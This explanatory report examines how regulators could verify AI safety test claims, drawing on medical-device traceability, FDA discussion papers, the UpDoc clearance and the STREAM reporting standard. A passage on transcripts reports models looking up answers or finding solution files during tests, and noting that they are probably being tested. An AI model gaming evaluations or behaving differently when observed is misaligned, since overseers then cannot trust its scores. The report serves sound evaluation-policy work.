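# The evidence a regulator would need to trust AI safety testing

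## What a regulator has to check, and what medical device rules ask for

Companies that develop large AI models test their safety before release using evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They then publish the scores and describe their safeguards in a model report, also called a model card or system card. A regulator who reads the report usually cannot trace a score back to the questions, answers and decisions behind it. Makers of medical device software work under stricter rules. They must link each potential source of harm to a measure against it and to a test of that measure, control every later change, and keep records that an inspector can follow. These linked records form an evidence trail. How much of an evidence trail AI developers should have to keep is still debated.

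Suppose a small company, the maker, sells an assistant that answers patients' typed questions about their medicines, including what dose to take. The assistant runs on a foundation model, a large model that another company trained for general use and that many products share. Kidneys clear many medicines from the body, so a dose that suits most adults can build up to a poisonous level in someone whose kidneys have failed. The assistant might recommend the standard dose to such a patient. The maker tells the regulator that it has tested for this, and that the assistant recommends an unsafe dose in answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions from kidney patients. The regulator has to decide what evidence it would need before believing that claim.

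### How an evaluation produces a number

Someone first writes questions or collects real ones, and a pharmacist records the safe dose range for each. A program sends every question to the assistant and stores the reply. The reply depends on the foundation model's weights (its learned numbers), the maker's standing instructions, the drug database the assistant consults, the filters on its output and the randomness setting. The same question can produce a different dose on a second try.

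The replies are free text, so a grader has to read each one and mark it safe or unsafe. The grader may be a pharmacist, a simple program that picks out the number of milligrams, or another language model with written marking instructions. A script then counts the marks and works out the rate. Finally, people at the company look at the rate, compare it with a threshold if they have set one, and decide whether to release the product.

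An error at any step in this chain can make the number wrong. The test questions might all open with "I have kidney failure", while real patients mention dialysis in passing or not at all. The script might drop replies that timed out, or count a refusal as a safe answer. If the grader catches only half of the unsafe doses, a measured rate of 1 in 1,000 means a true rate of 2 in 1,000. And if the company picked its threshold after seeing the score, meeting the threshold adds no evidence of safety, because the company could have chosen one that the score already met.

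A model report normally shows little of this. It gives the name of the test, the score, often a comparison with an earlier model, and some description of the method. The full set of questions, the individual replies, the grader's error rate, the discarded runs and the reasoning behind the release decision mostly stay inside the company. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since published test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well because they were trained on the answers. That is a reason to keep the questions off the internet, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator.

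### Four questions about a test claim

The regulator has to check whether the maker tested the right thing. The claim concerns doses for people with kidney failure. Textbook questions on kidney dosing would measure whether the assistant can state the right dose, but not whether it detects that the person asking has kidney failure. To judge whether the tests are the right ones, the regulator needs to know what the product is for, which harms the maker considered, and which test covers each harm.

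A regulator has to check whether the maker tested the system properly, and part of that check is arithmetic. If the true rate of unsafe doses were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance that *n* independent questions would all get safe answers would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000. So a maker who wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 at the customary 95% confidence needs about 3,000 questions without a single unsafe dose, and more if any answer is unsafe. A clean run of 200 questions would still be compatible with a rate of 1 in 67. The calculation also assumes that the questions resemble those of real patients and that the grader makes no mistakes, and the regulator needs evidence for both.

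A regulator has to check whether the maker tested the same product it is deploying. A test score applies only to the configuration tested, which includes everything that shapes the deployed model's output: weights, instructions, filters, tools, settings and serving software. The maker may have tested last month's version, or the foundation model without the drug database. The foundation model's supplier may also have updated it since the test.

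A regulator has to check that the test record is complete and unaltered, so it needs a record that shows every run and that nobody can edit undetected. Without one, a maker could run the test five times and report only the best result. The record can also mislead without anyone being dishonest, as when an engineer fixes a bug, runs the test again and overwrites the first set of answers, including the failures.

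Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, a maker could keep an accurate, tamper-proof log of 3,000 correctly marked answers from a model that it never shipped.

### The medical device file

Device makers deal with questions like these by keeping a file. Its contents vary with the country and the device's risk, but the outline is stable. The invented assistant's file would look roughly like this.

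| Record | What it holds | The invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The maker's statement of what the product is for, for whom and in what setting | Dose advice on common prescription medicines, for adults at home |
| Hazards and risk controls | Potential sources of harm, and measures that make each one less likely or less harmful | Standard dose for a patient with kidney failure; the assistant asks about kidney disease first |
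| Requirements | What the product must do, in terms that a test can settle | For listed medicines, no dose until the user has answered the kidney question |
| Verification | Evidence that the product meets its written requirements | Stored test conversations in which the question comes before the dose |
| Validation | Evidence that the product meets its users' needs in its intended use | A study in which kidney patients use the assistant and pharmacists check the advice they receive |
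| Change records | What changed, why, who approved it and which tests the maker repeated | A new version of the foundation model; the kidney tests run again |

Verification and validation are easy to confuse, but an assistant can pass the first and fail the second. Suppose the assistant asks every user, "Do you have renal impairment?" It passes verification because it meets the written requirement. If many patients do not know the phrase and answer no, it fails validation.

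The file records links from each hazard to its risk control, then to a requirement, a test and the result. This is called traceability. A reviewer can start from the danger to kidney patients and follow the links to a stored conversation, or start from a failed test and follow them back to the patients at risk.

Three international standards describe most of the work. ISO 14971 covers risk management, which means finding hazards, estimating the risks, and controlling them. IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning to maintenance. ISO 13485 covers the quality management system, the company-wide procedures that this work follows. Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024), in *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, add standards for health software safety and for usability to the core list. They note that a maker in the European Union may choose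 another route, but that following a standard the EU has matched to its legislation brings a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both medicines and medical devices. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists what the agency recommends that a maker submit before marketing a device. Besides the risk file, requirements and tests, the list includes a diagram of the software's architecture, a version history and a list of unresolved anomalies (known faults still in the product).

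For decades, US rules used the term "design controls" for planning, checking and recording a product's design, and older papers still use it. Since 2 February 2026, the US quality rules have been based on ISO 13485 and no longer use the term. Clause 7.3 of the standard still requires this work, and the FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar.

### Proposals to borrow from the FDA

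Several groups have asked whether all or part of this regime could apply to AI models in general. The most ambitious proposal is *Safe before sale* (2023), for which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts. It follows the FDA's approach to Class III devices, the highest of three risk classes, and recommends that foundation models themselves require approval. Developers would have to demonstrate safety before sale, with third-party audits as part of the process, and products for critical or high-risk uses would need a further approval. The Class III standard is demanding, and only about 2% of software devices fall into that class, according to a footnote in the report.

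Early in 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American policy group, published *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, a memo from a meeting of specialists on the FDA and on AI. The institute thought the FDA's methods carry over best to finished applications, where someone can check safety and benefit against an actual use. It saw a possibly intractable problem with foundation models, because nobody can list all the potential harms in advance. It still held that documentation to FDA standards would greatly improve on current practice, and that product makers need records from the developers of the underlying models before they can evaluate anything.

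Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were also cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They examined approval regulation, in which a producer must carry out experiments to get a government licence. They argued that a simple copy of it would suit the most advanced models poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and partly because the harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to. The United States has no such approval regime for foundation models. The EU and California require developers of the most capable models to document some of their safety work, and Britain has yet to legislate.

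All these proposals face the same objection, which is that device rules assume a fixed product with a defined use. Granlund and colleagues observe that the established expectations for device design assume "a fairly static risk profile", which a system that keeps learning after release does not have. The Ada Lovelace Institute conceded that medical devices are not general purpose and that the FDA therefore assesses safety in narrow contexts. In a briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the FDA said that developers do not typically create foundation models for any one product, and that a model's ability to take on new tasks can make it hard to confirm the limits of a device's intended use. If the intended use is unclear, the agency may struggle to assign a risk class and therefore to determine which requirements apply.

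Without a defined use, a developer cannot complete the list of hazards, and the rest of the device file depends on that list. This objection seems close to fatal for any plan to approve a foundation model as safe in general. It is a much weaker objection to a claim about the medicines assistant, whose maker can write down a use and hold the product to it. The lack of a fixed product is a separate problem. It makes test results go out of date, which is a reason for stricter change records.

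The four questions don't depend on an approval regime either. A developer who reports that a general-purpose model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request is making a specific claim based on a specific test. A regulator can ask which version the developer tested, how many runs there were and who marked the answers, whatever the model is for.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA opened discussion of the matter for medical devices by publishing *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper concerns devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper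 received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

Firm rules could take years. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy developed from individual decisions.

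Regulators have made hardly any decisions about generative AI devices. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services, cites UpDoc, a product with a language-model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. By its description, UpDoc converses with users but follows a fixed protocol internally, which may explain the disagreement.

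The main tool in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is a grid for judging the risk of a software function. One axis is what the function does, with four levels: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

The FDA's examples, as relayed by Innolitics, show how the axes combine. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain, or on how to adjust a background dose of insulin, ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment by itself for a stroke.

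The invented assistant would rank near the insulin example, because it tells a patient how much to take and an overdose in kidney failure can kill. Its maker could not easily argue for a lower ranking. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer's reliability. A conversation can also begin with general information and become more directive.

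Lenz likens the grid to ISO 14971, under which makers weigh the probability of harm against its severity, because a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone when there is less human oversight. The comparison holds only partly. A function's autonomy indicates how easily an error can go unnoticed by a person, but not how often the software errs, which is what the maker's figure of 1 in 1,000 refers to. The grid can therefore help a regulator decide how much evidence to ask for, but not judge whether that evidence is sound.

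The grid is also unfinished. Covington notes that the FDA has not matched its regions to amounts of evidence or to the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants them refined (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Lenz's more basic complaint is that the criteria for passing a test should come from the product's written requirements, and the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for software whose outputs vary.

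For evaluation before marketing, the agency is considering an approach loosely based on how medicine examines and licenses clinicians, with benchmark tests in ten areas and then confirmation in clinical settings. It is considering this because traditional testing samples a product's possible inputs and outputs, and generative AI may have too large a range for that. The agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model alone (paper quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

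For the medicines assistant, this would mean that the maker has to test the whole configuration that patients use, even if the foundation model's own report shows an excellent score on medical questions. This answers much of the objection about defined use, because the maker of a finished device can state what it is for, even when the model inside it has no particular purpose. The objection about a fixed product remains, because the maker depends on a component that it cannot fully inspect and that its supplier can change. The FDA has asked for advice on, among other things, how a maker should detect such a change.

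## Tracing each hazard to a test

Device makers record the links between hazards and tests in a table called a traceability matrix. Each row starts with something that could hurt a patient and ends with a judgement about the risk that remains after testing. The row below is for the invented medicines assistant, with its columns stacked. Its codes, test and result are also invented.

| Column | Entry |
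|---|---|
| Hazard (HAZ-07) | A dose too high for someone whose kidneys have failed |
| Cause | The patient does not mention kidney disease, and the model assumes healthy kidneys |
| Risk control | A separate program holds back every dose until the patient has answered a question about kidney disease |
| Requirement (SRS-21) | For each listed medicine, show no dose before the user answers. After "yes" or "not sure", show no dose and refer the user to a pharmacist |
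| Test (SYS-44) | 3,000 simulated conversations with kidney patients who answer truthfully. One standard dose is enough to fail |
| Result | Pass: no standard dose in 3,000 conversations |
| Remaining risk | Kidney patients who wrongly answer "no" still get the standard dose |

The last entry could still disprove the maker's claim, despite the good result. Suppose the maker runs a study with real kidney patients and finds that 2 in 100 wrongly answer "no", because they misread the question or think that dialysis has solved the problem. Even if the program that holds back doses never fails, the assistant would then give the standard dose to 20 in every 1,000 of these patients, twenty times the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. The maker would have to ask the question differently, or take the answer from medical records, and then work through the row again.

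### What the rules ask for at each link

The FDA's 2023 guidance on software submissions covers every step in tracing a hazard to a test. It is not binding, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way. The maker starts from the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, then lists the hazards that could follow and their causes. It also writes down which risks it will accept, and should do this before first evaluating them so that it cannot choose its limit after seeing the score.

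Next the maker estimates the risk, which in ISO 14971 combines the probability and severity of harm. For software, it helps to split the probability in two:

P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure)

The FDA warns that the probability of a software failure is often hard to estimate, and that an unrealistically low estimate can lead to the wrong risk controls. Where a worst-case estimate is appropriate, it advises makers to set the probability of failure to 1. For the medicines assistant, this means assuming that the model will overlook the kidney failure and asking what else would prevent an overdose. If the maker can answer only that the model is usually right, nothing else would prevent it. This is why the risk control in the row is in a separate program.

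Measuring the model's failure rate on thousands of questions would not fix this, because real patients may ask different ones.

The guidance ranks design changes, such as the program that withholds doses, first among risk controls. Protective measures come next, such as a filter that blocks any message containing a dose above the kidney limit, and warnings come last. The maker also has to consider whether a control creates new hazards. For example, a patient with healthy kidneys who answers "not sure" gets no dose from the assistant and might skip a medicine they need.

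A maker has to verify both that it has put the control in place and that the control reduces the risk. Test SYS-44 provides the first kind of evidence, and the study with real patients provides the second. The FDA suggests giving every item a code, so that a reviewer can trace each hazard to its requirement, design specification and tests. Because a failure of the assistant could kill someone, its maker would also submit test protocols and results for individual parts of the software and for how the parts work together. If the remaining risk is above the limit and the maker can't reduce it further, the maker has to demonstrate that the product's benefits outweigh the risk.

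*Medical Device Software Traceability*, by Mc Caffery, Casey and colleagues, compiles the traceability requirements in the international standards, using editions that are now old. Under the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, makers must use traceability to show that they have applied risk management to each identified hazard. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 is more detailed. It requires a maker to trace a hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, then to the specific software cause, the risk control, and the verification of that control. The maker must also trace its system tests to the software requirements.

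ISO has prepared ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion to ISO 14971 for machine learning. ISO (2025) put the final draft to a vote in August of that year. The draft leaves the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged and adds guidance on risks that arise from machine learning, including badly managed data, unwanted bias and faults in training or testing. Its annexes give examples of hazards and discuss devices that act with some autonomy.

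Two points in the draft apply directly to the matrix. Makers should set acceptance criteria when they develop the concept, and they should keep test data separate from training data. A company that trains its own model can do the latter, but the maker of the medicines assistant did not train the foundation model, so it may be unable to find out whether the training data included its test questions.

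### Reading the matrix in both directions

A reviewer who reads forwards picks a hazard and follows its row towards a result. Suppose one row concerns parents who ask the assistant about a dose for a child. The product is for adults, but this misuse is foreseeable. The row has a risk control (the assistant declines) and a written requirement but no test, so the maker has never checked that the assistant does decline.

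Reading backwards means starting from a test and looking for the hazard it addresses. Suppose the file contains a score of 96% on 500 pharmacy exam questions, and no hazard leads to it. The score supports no safety claim until someone can name the danger it bears on. Reading backwards can also find hazards missing from the file. Suppose another test checks that the assistant never confuses micrograms with milligrams. An engineer added the test after noticing a bug, but nobody added a row for the hazard, which is a thousandfold overdose.

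A computer can do both checks with little effort by looking for empty cells. But a link records only that somebody believed a test covered a hazard. If the maker linked the kidney hazard to the pharmacy exam, the matrix would be full but would contain no evidence that the assistant notices kidney failure. The reviewer has to open the test and judge whether it fits the hazard.

### Does traceability help?

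In a controlled experiment reported in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (2015), Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed gave 71 programmers real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. The participants had traceability links for only half of the tasks. With the links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. This is good evidence that links help people who change software, but only indirect evidence about regulators, who judge software without changing it.

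In *Preventing Defects* (2017), Rempel and Mäder examined 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects and found that more complete traceability was associated with a lower expected defect rate. The study was observational, so part of the association may arise because careful teams probably both keep better links and write better code.

The study closest to a regulator's work is less encouraging. Mäder, Paul Jones, Yi Zhang and Jane Cleland-Huang examined the traceability information in ten manufacturer submissions to the FDA in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013). They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for reviewers to assess the products' safety in good time. The sample is small, but these manufacturers knew that a regulator would read their links, so requiring a traceability matrix evidently does not guarantee a usable one.

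Lack of instruction may be part of the reason. Mc Caffery and colleagues found that the standards call for traceability but that makers have little guidance on how to do it well. They also stress that a team must trace safety requirements while building the system, not afterward. Links added the week before a submission can look the same as links that guided the design.

None of the three studies measured injuries to patients. Software faults have continued under these rules. Mc Caffery and colleagues report that the FDA attributed 78 device recalls to software in the year to November 2010. Nobody knows how many recalls there would have been without traceability. The case for traceability therefore rests mostly on the modest benefit that people find the relevant evidence faster and make fewer mistakes with it.

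### The same chain for a general-purpose model

Developers of general-purpose models use a looser version of this chain for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The developer first writes a threat model describing who might cause the harm, how, and what stops them now. The developer then identifies which model capability would remove that obstacle, chooses a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to measure it, and sets a threshold before running the test.

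In another invented example, a developer worries that its model could help people without laboratory training to grow a dangerous virus. Experts advise that such people usually fail because they cannot work out why an experiment went wrong. The developer therefore measures the model's ability to troubleshoot, using a benchmark of troubleshooting problems. It decides in advance to rule the danger out if the model does no better than untrained people with a search engine. It will rule the danger in if untrained people who use the model match trained ones in a supervised trial with harmless organisms.

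The two thresholds need different tests. If troubleshooting is the obstacle, a model that cannot troubleshoot does not remove it. A low score is therefore reassuring, provided the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability. A high score is much weaker evidence, because a model that answers written problems well may still be of little help in the lab. STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, calls for developers to state what results would rule a capability in or out.

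A model can easily fall between the thresholds. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. This resembles the FDA's advice to set a probability to 1. When a developer cannot estimate a risk with confidence, it assumes the worse case and adds the controls.

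### Where the chain breaks for foundation models

The developer of a foundation model cannot complete the list of hazards without a defined use for the model. A matrix with 40 tested hazards looks the same whether the true number is 41 or 4,000. Tracing hazards to tests cannot reveal a hazard missing from the list, and tracing tests back to hazards reveals one only if somebody happened to write a test for it.

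The link from a hazard to its cause also fails for language models. In ordinary software, the "specific software cause" that IEC 62304 requires might be a line of code that converts units wrongly. A programmer can correct the line and confirm that the fault has gone. When a language model ignores a remark about dialysis, the maker can identify the model as the part of the software responsible, but usually cannot say what went wrong inside it. The ISO draft acknowledges that these algorithms' conclusions are hard to explain because the algorithms are opaque. The maker can retrain the model or reword its instructions and test again, but the new result is only statistical evidence that the fault has become rarer.

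A device file often links one hazard to several tests, whereas in foundation model testing one benchmark often has to cover several dangers. A developer might cite the same virology questions as evidence about weapons, laboratory accidents and bad medical advice. If those questions leak into the training data, all three rows of the matrix lose their support, even though each still lists a test. The dangers may also need different thresholds, since a level of skill that is harmless in one setting may be harmful in another.

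Even a benchmark that covers only one danger may measure it badly. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper lists three problems with public benchmarks: contamination (the model has seen the questions in training), saturation (models score so high that the test cannot distinguish between them) and questions that do not represent real use.

The effect of these problems depends on what the benchmark is for. Contamination raises the score. On a test of medical skill, this makes a product look safer than it is, but on a test of a dangerous skill, it makes the model look more dangerous. Saturation matters most to a developer who hopes to rule a danger out, because once every new model scores near the top, the benchmark can no longer help show that a model lacks the dangerous skill.

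A developer can fix much of this by writing private questions, using a separate benchmark for each danger and checking scores against trials with people. Even then, the tests will not cover hazards that are missing from the list.

### Sampling competencies: the FDA's ten elements

The FDA's discussion paper describes an approach modelled on medical licensing, which tests a product without a complete list of hazards by sampling its skills. Innolitics lists the paper's ten elements for benchmark tests. The choice among them would depend on a device's intended use and risk.

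| Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | How quickly the device sends a worsening patient for help; false reassurance; needless alarm |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Attempts to manipulate the device; long conversations that drift; refusing too much also counts as failure |
| S.3 Calibration and deferral | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
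| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on an answer too early |
| E.3 Working with quantities | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Clear language, empathy, pressure on the patient, too much trust in the machine |
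| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, rewordings, changes in the order of information |
| R.2 Performance across groups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| A.1 Acting with tools | Planning within safe limits; noticing tool errors; a human check before irreversible steps |

The paper's principles for running these tests would be familiar to a device maker. Innolitics reports that the maker would set its methods and acceptance criteria before testing. Whoever marks the answers, whether a person or a language model, would be independent of both the maker and the developer of the foundation model. Covington concludes from the paper that the agency does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

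Element E.3 covers dosing by kidney function, which is only part of the hazard for the medicines assistant. The assistant has to find out about the kidney failure (E.2), work out the dose (E.3) and do both however the patient phrases the question (R.1). Suppose it succeeds 99% of the time at each, and the failures are independent. It then succeeds at all three about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) and fails about 30 kidney patients in 1,000, which is thirty times the maker's limit. So even with high scores on all three, the maker still needs a test that runs the whole conversation for the hazard it has named.

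The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. An examiner can infer a lot from a sample because human skills tend to go together. The less this holds for a language model, the less a sample reveals about untested situations. A pharmacist who can calculate a dose for a dialysis patient will rarely forget what dialysis implies, but a model may do the calculation perfectly and still overlook a patient's passing mention of dialysis.

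The ten elements therefore work better as a check on the hazard list than as a replacement for it. A maker who checks the list against each element may notice that it has no row for patients with limited literacy, or for conversations that drift from general facts into dosing advice.

### Narrowing the product: the UpDoc clearance

Makers can also narrow what a product does until they can list its hazards. The best-known example is UpDoc, an app for people with diabetes that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281.

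The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a narrow use for the app, which gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes by prescription only. A healthcare provider sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting them and the blood glucose target. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking. One component, the "Conversation Service", talks to the patient, and the app computes each dose from the provider's settings.

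The clearance letter and the company's own summary, published by the FDA (2025), add details about the safeguards. No adjustment can change a dose by more than 20% unless the provider specifies otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Because of this rule, the maker does not have to foresee every symptom when listing hazards.

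The company did no clinical testing. A 510(k) clearance requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an insulin calculator whose users enter data by keypad. The FDA reviewed studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, an analysis of software hazards, and specifications that traced the intended use to the software's functions. Later changes under the company's authorised plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

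It is unclear from the public record whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. Neither FDA document mentions artificial intelligence or a language model. In June 2026 the company announced that it had the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, and the law firm McGuireWoods connects this announcement to the December clearance. Steptoe, another law firm, explains that a language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm sets the dose. The US health department says that no authorised device is generative, but it may not be counting devices that work this way.

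The FDA was evidently willing to clear UpDoc, an insulin calculator that patients can talk to. But the agency's public documents do not describe any test of a language model, so we do not know how it would judge one.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from patents and company statements that the language model turns conversation into structured data, which a fixed protocol then uses. If that is right, the main danger shifts from the model inventing a dose to the model passing the wrong facts to the protocol.

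The maker of the medicines assistant could copy this design. The language model would only fill in a form with the medicine, the patient's age and an entry for kidney disease ("yes", "no" or "unknown"), and a fixed table would supply the dose. The hazard in row HAZ-07 would stay the same, but its cause would change. If a patient writes "I've been on dialysis since March" and the model enters "no", the table will return the standard dose every time.

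This cause is much easier to test. The maker can collect thousands of such remarks, have pharmacists decide the right entry for each, and use a simple program to count the mismatches. The maker can also show patients the completed form, ask them to correct it, and withhold the dose whenever the entry is "unknown".

In exchange, the maker gives up most of what a language model can do. The assistant could no longer discuss a medicine missing from its table or answer a question its form does not anticipate. A company that sells a general-purpose model cannot accept these limits without abandoning its product. Meanwhile, patients can ask an ordinary commercial chatbot the same question about their dose. MedTech Dive reports that such chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told the outlet that she considers asking them such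 questions one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

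## What a test record must contain

The matrix for the invented medicines assistant summarizes its kidney test in one line: no standard dose in 3,000 conversations. To check that result or repeat the test, an outsider needs the test record. The table lists what the record might contain, with invented entries.

| Part of the record | Entry for test SYS-44 | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
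| Plan and pass mark | Signed a week before the first run. One standard dose fails the test | Whether the maker chose the pass mark after seeing a score |
| Questions | 300 patient cases, each worded in ten ways. Who wrote them, when, and who has seen them | Whether they resemble real questions |
| Set-up | Model version, instructions, drug database, filters, randomness setting, and the company that ran the model | Whether the maker tested the product that patients will use |
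| Number of runs | One conversation for each wording | Whether a repeat might turn out differently |
| Transcripts | All 3,000 conversations in full, with every database query | Whether the marks fit what the assistant wrote |
| Grader | A language model with written instructions. It caught 291 of 300 unsafe replies that pharmacists had planted | How many unsafe doses the marking may have missed |
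| Exclusions | 14 conversations that timed out and that the maker ran again | Whether any failures disappeared this way |
| Earlier runs | One full run on the same questions, with 4 standard doses. The maker then changed the instructions | Whether the reported result is the best of several |

The full record shows that the 3,000 conversations cover only 300 patients and that the assistant had already failed the test once on the same questions. A regulator who saw only the perfect score would miss both facts. They weaken the maker's claim, though the maker has done nothing dishonest and its product may well be safe.

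Official guidance calls for most of these entries. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most detailed. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. It advises testers to keep everything the model received and wrote, and the marking log too if another model did the marking. They should also record the model's version, the company that ran it, the exact version of the test code, and every setting they tried and discarded, with reasons. They should label each log as a debugging run or a final run. Testers have to add the label before the run, because otherwise they could relabel a failed final run as debugging.

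Transcripts matter because a score may not show how the model earned it. The network warns that models sometimes search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. They also misread instructions, or refuse in ways that a scoring program miscounts. A transcript may also show the model remarking that it is probably being tested, in which case it might behave differently with real users.

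The guidance is voluntary and covers only tests with automatic marking. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, announced a similar voluntary draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### STREAM, a checklist for public reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed standard for what developers should publish. It has 28 criteria in six categories, written for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

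| Category | Criteria | What the report has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger and the capability in question; scores that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions; origin of the answer key; who or what marked the answers, how, and with how much agreement |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out the model's full ability |
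| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why a human comparison would not work and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions; results that would have changed them; forecasts; time allowed for interpretation before release; disagreements |

The elicitation criteria matter most when a developer cites a low score as reassurance. A model may score badly because it lacks the skill, because the tester wrote a poor prompt, or because its safeguards made it refuse. Only the first would reassure anyone worried about a user who gets past the safeguards.

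Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. To meet the minimum for the model version, the developer must state which versions it tested and whether any was identical to the released one. To get the whole point, a developer that tested only earlier versions must also estimate how much their abilities differ from the released model's.

STREAM scores disclosure rather than test quality, so a bad test can get a perfect score, though a reader would at least be able to see that it was bad. For example, a developer who never compared its automatic grader with human experts can still get full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why. The criteria also require less than a regulator needs, since they require one sample answer rather than every transcript and don't require a list of abandoned runs.

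### What three developers disclosed in 2025

In October 2025 three of STREAM's authors, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, published the first comparison of the standard with real reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle disagreements. One person did the first scoring of the Gemini report. The three sent their judgments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

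The count was 23 criteria rather than 28, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives (a test has either human graders or a model grader, for instance). Sixteen of the 23 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, eight of them in full. No report met any of the other seven, even in part, including a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have led the company to a different conclusion.

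For any single test, the reports did worse than those totals suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

OpenAI's o3 report omitted results from a harder format of one test, which could have misled readers about whether a danger was growing. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a format that requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of the OpenAI report would have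 concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, when it was considerably better.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the two pairs of scores are not perfectly comparable. These complications strengthen the case for recording the format and the question set, because the test had the same name throughout.

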